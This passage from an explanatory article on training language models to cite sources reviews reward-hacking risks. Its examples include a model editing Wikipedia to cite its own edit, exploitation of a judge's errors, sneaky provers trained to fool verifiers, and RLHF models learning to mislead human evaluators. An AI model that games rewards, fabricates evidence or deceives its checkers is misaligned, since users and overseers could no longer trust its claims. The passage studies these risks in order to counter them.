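| Writing what the judge wrongly accepts | The judge's mistake counts as a success | Check samples with people or a different judge |

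Shao and colleagues give copying as an example of a shortcut that their evolving criteria can catch. A fixed list of criteria can penalise only the shortcuts its writer foresaw. Evolving criteria may still miss subtle shortcuts, because the model that writes them has to detect a shortcut before it can penalise it.

A model with enough access could also create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues describe how a model that could fill in web forms might edit a Wikipedia page and then cite it. If it did this once by chance and earned a high score, training would reinforce the behaviour. They considered the risk very low for WebGPT, which could only search and follow existing links.

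Training can also magnify a judge's mistakes. In tests by Leung and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini accepted an estimated 14% of bad citations and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 2%. Suppose a model in training writes eight answers, each with one bad citation. If the judge's mistakes are independent, GPT-5.4-mini will accept at least one bad citation about 70% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B about 15%. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the accepted one.

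In practice, a judge's mistakes probably follow patterns, which makes the problem worse. If a judge tends to accept any page on the right subject, the model can learn to cite such pages whether or not they support its claims. A strict judge may reject many sound citations, as GPT-OSS-120B did, and a model trained on its verdicts might learn to avoid any claim whose support isn't obvious.

It isn't clear how good a judge has to be. Leung and colleagues cite Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who found that training with weak judges raised scores from those judges but not from a stronger panel. They also cite Burns and colleagues (2023), who found that models improved substantially under weaker supervisors. A sensible precaution is to keep one judge out of training and stop training when that judge's scores no longer rise with the reward.

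### Removing the source

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, calculate a reward without a judge or human labels. Like ContextCite, their method removes text from a document to see what changes. A good citation should be *necessary*, so that the statement becomes unlikely without the cited sentences, and *sufficient*, so that it stays likely with those sentences alone. The reward is

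log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*),

where *r* is the statement, *C* is the whole document, *E* is the cited sentences, and *p* is the probability that the model writes the statement after reading that text.

Suppose an assistant writes that a town's electricity bill for street lighting fell from £400,000 to £160,000, and the report gives the two figures in separate sentences. Given the whole report, the statement has a probability of 0.5. The table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

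| Cited sentences | Probability without them | Probability with them alone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences about the bill | 0.05 | 0.40 | log(0.40 / 0.05) = 2.08 |
| Only one of them | 0.10 | 0.10 | log(0.10 / 0.10) = 0 |
| An unrelated sentence | 0.50 | 0.05 | log(0.05 / 0.50) = −2.30 |
| Both, plus 20 others | 0.05 | 0.50 | log(0.50 / 0.05) = 2.30 |

The formula correctly rewards citing both sentences more than citing one, but it gives the highest reward to the citation with 20 unnecessary sentences. Those sentences add context that makes the statement a little more likely, and the formula doesn't penalise length.

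Chuang and colleagues started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that could already write citations, generated up to ten alternative citations for each statement, and chose the one with the highest reward. They discarded any that covered more than 384 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), unless it was a single sentence. They then trained the model to prefer the chosen citations to its original ones. When an original citation was shorter than the chosen one, they padded it with random nearby sentences so that the model couldn't learn simply to prefer longer citations.

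This padding made citations shorter and more precise. On questions that required several documents, citation precision was 82.3% with padding and 62.9% without it, and the average citation grew from 106 tokens to 153 without it. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 also made citations longer, at 195 tokens, and lowered F1 from 71.5 to 64.4.

Across five datasets, the method raised F1 from 73.8 to 77.9, or to 79.1 when the trained model also chose among several citations when answering. These scores are better evidence than scores from the reward itself, because a different model, GPT-4o, judged the citations. Answer accuracy barely changed.

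Like ContextCite's scores, the reward measures how much a cited sentence influenced the model's statement, not whether it supports that statement. It can therefore favour a sentence that the model misinterpreted and undervalue a sound citation for a fact the model could have stated without the source. The method also selects citations without changing the statements, so it can't correct a claim that no source supports.

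### Finding the right paper

A model in training can't make the claims trivial if someone else wrote them. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, took passages from published computer science papers, hid one citation in each, and trained a model to find the cited paper. The model could take five actions, such as searching an index of research papers or reading a paper, and it had to choose its answer from its search results, so it couldn't invent a reference. The reward was 1 for the right paper and 0 for anything else.

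The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on only 350 passages. The model tried each passage eight times, and training favoured the attempts that did better than the average of the eight. Training took about six and a half hours on four graphics processors.

Training raised accuracy on 299 passages from later papers from 49.4% to 59.8%. GPT-5.4-mini scored 63.7%, and the larger open model Gemma 4 31B scored 72.0%. Most of the gain came from better searches. After training, the right paper appeared in the results 68% of the time, up from 59%. When it appeared, the model chose it 88% of the time, up from 84%. For a passage about refusals being "mediated by a single direction", the original model ended up searching for psychology and neuroscience topics, while the trained model kept the distinctive words in its searches and found the paper. Accuracy on biomedical papers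 also rose, from 42.9% to 54.1%, although the training data included none.

Giving the model an extra 0.1 reward whenever the right paper appeared in its search results didn't help. With the 350 passages, accuracy was only 52.0%. With 1,000 passages, the two rewards performed about equally well.

Authors also cite papers for background, so the test doesn't measure whether the chosen paper supports the passage. The researchers checked 100 passages and judged that the author's citation directly supported the claim in 68 and partly supported it in five. In 15, another paper could also have been a reasonable choice, but the reward would count it as wrong. A developer would therefore need a separate reward for choosing papers that support the claim.

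### Training against a checker

All these rewards concern sources, but users also have to follow an assistant's reasoning. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions to school maths problems that a weaker model could check. The stronger model is the *prover* and the weaker one is the *verifier*. Each round has three steps:

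1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives new problems with an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky.
3. When it is helpful, the prover earns most for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. When it is sneaky, it earns most for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions to get better at spotting well-disguised errors. The helpful prover then has to satisfy a verifier that is harder to fool.

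Over the rounds of training, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones, which contained increasingly subtle errors. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that the effects of training with a small model carried over to people. The training also produced a model that is good at deceiving people, which a developer would have to keep out of any product.

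The helpful prover, whose solutions were easier to check, was more accurate than the original model but less accurate than a prover trained only to get the right answer. The researchers call this lost accuracy a *legibility tax*. People found the solutions from the prover trained only for correctness hard to evaluate.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows that models trained with imperfect rewards based on human approval can learn to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them of wrong answers. The researchers also tried a perfect reward, which the model earned only if its answer was right or its program passed every test. Correctness increased, but people's approval increased only slightly or even fell. This reward gave the model no incentive to explain itself well, so evaluators often said they were unsure about its answers to questions.

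Rewarding only correctness made answers hard to check in one experiment and unconvincing in the other, while rewarding approval could make wrong answers persuasive. The helpful prover's answers had to be correct and convincing, and its verifier had been trained on attempts to deceive it. This worked on maths problems with known answers, but most research questions don't have an answer key. A version for research assistants could reward claims that a source supports and that a weaker model can confirm from the quoted passage. People would still have to label whether the source supports the claim in enough examples to keep the verifier accurate.

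### Training, instructions and software

For small models, training improves citations far more than instructions do. The table shows scores from Chuang and colleagues' experiments, including some published earlier for the same test.

| Model | Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions and one example | 19.7 |
| GPT-4o | Instructions and one example | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Training on cited answers | 73.8 |
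| Llama-3.1-8B | The same, then SelfCite | 79.1 |

Training can also change how a model handles citations internally. To a language model, a marker such as "[2]" is just a symbol. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) replace the model's internal representation of each marker with an average of the words in the cited document. They report 5.8% higher citation quality and 17.4% higher correctness than the best earlier trained system they compared it with.

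Instructing a model costs less than training it, and instructions are easier to change. A developer can try Arnold's "Direct Quotes" format in an afternoon, or use different rules for lawyers and journalists. More capable models also seem to follow such instructions fairly well, but instructions can't make up for text the model hasn't seen. In the smoothing tests, instructions helped Claude Sonnet 5, but it improved much more when it also had the full documents.

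Software is better than training for anything it can guarantee. After its first stage of training, GopherCite quoted sources perfectly about 75% of the time. Menick and colleagues then used software that allowed only words from the source inside a quotation, which made every quotation exact. Software can also choose between finished answers. On short factual questions, 50% of the first-stage model's answers were plausible and supported. Reinforcement learning raised this to 61%. Having the first-stage model write 64 answers to each question and using the reward model to pick the best raised it to 80%, but required generating many more answers.

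Developers should use software to make sure quotations are exact and links work, and use instructions to set the format. Training is most useful for judgements that are hard to reduce to rules, such as which page to cite or when to decline.

### A reward for checkability

A reward for checkability would have to measure how many errors real users catch and how long they take. The experiment by Irons and colleagues gives an idea of how such a reward might work. The table uses that experiment's estimates for 100 answers, 30 of them wrong. The last column assumes that catching an error is worth £5, rejecting a right answer costs £1, and a user's time costs 50p a minute.

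| Evidence shown | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Minutes | Errors caught per minute | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 22 | 6 | 76 | 0.29 | £66 |
| Three passages | 24 | 11 | 55 | 0.44 | £82 |
| AI explanation | 12 | 1 | 42 | 0.29 | £38 |

Passages score best on both measures. The full document and the explanation tie on errors caught per minute, even though people with the document caught nearly twice as many errors. A reward based only on that rate would score the two equally, so net value is a better target.

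The developer would have to plant the errors that users are meant to catch, because a model that supplied its own could raise its score by making obvious mistakes. The developer would also have to reward accuracy separately. Planted errors need to resemble real ones. When Chuang and colleagues trained a model to prefer its original citations to randomly shifted ones, its F1 score fell from 64.1 to 41.6, probably because random shifts don't look like the mistakes models make. A sneaky prover, which is a model trained to write convincing wrong answers, might supply more realistic errors.

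This would take a lot of work, but not a prohibitive amount. If users made 20 judgements on each of 10,000 answers, at 33 seconds per judgement, they would spend about 1,800 hours, half as long as the comparisons for WebGPT took. Twenty judgements provide little information about any one answer, but a reward model could learn from all 200,000 which kinds of answer help people catch errors. The developer would then need to keep testing the reward model with new users, because the assistant could learn to exploit it too.

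No published system appears to have been trained on how long people take to check its claims or whether they catch planted errors. GopherCite's raters judged whether a quotation supported a claim, but its reward included neither measure. The prover-verifier game comes closest, because the prover has to make its work checkable while an opponent produces realistic errors. But a small model did the checking during training, and people's judgements were used only to test the result.
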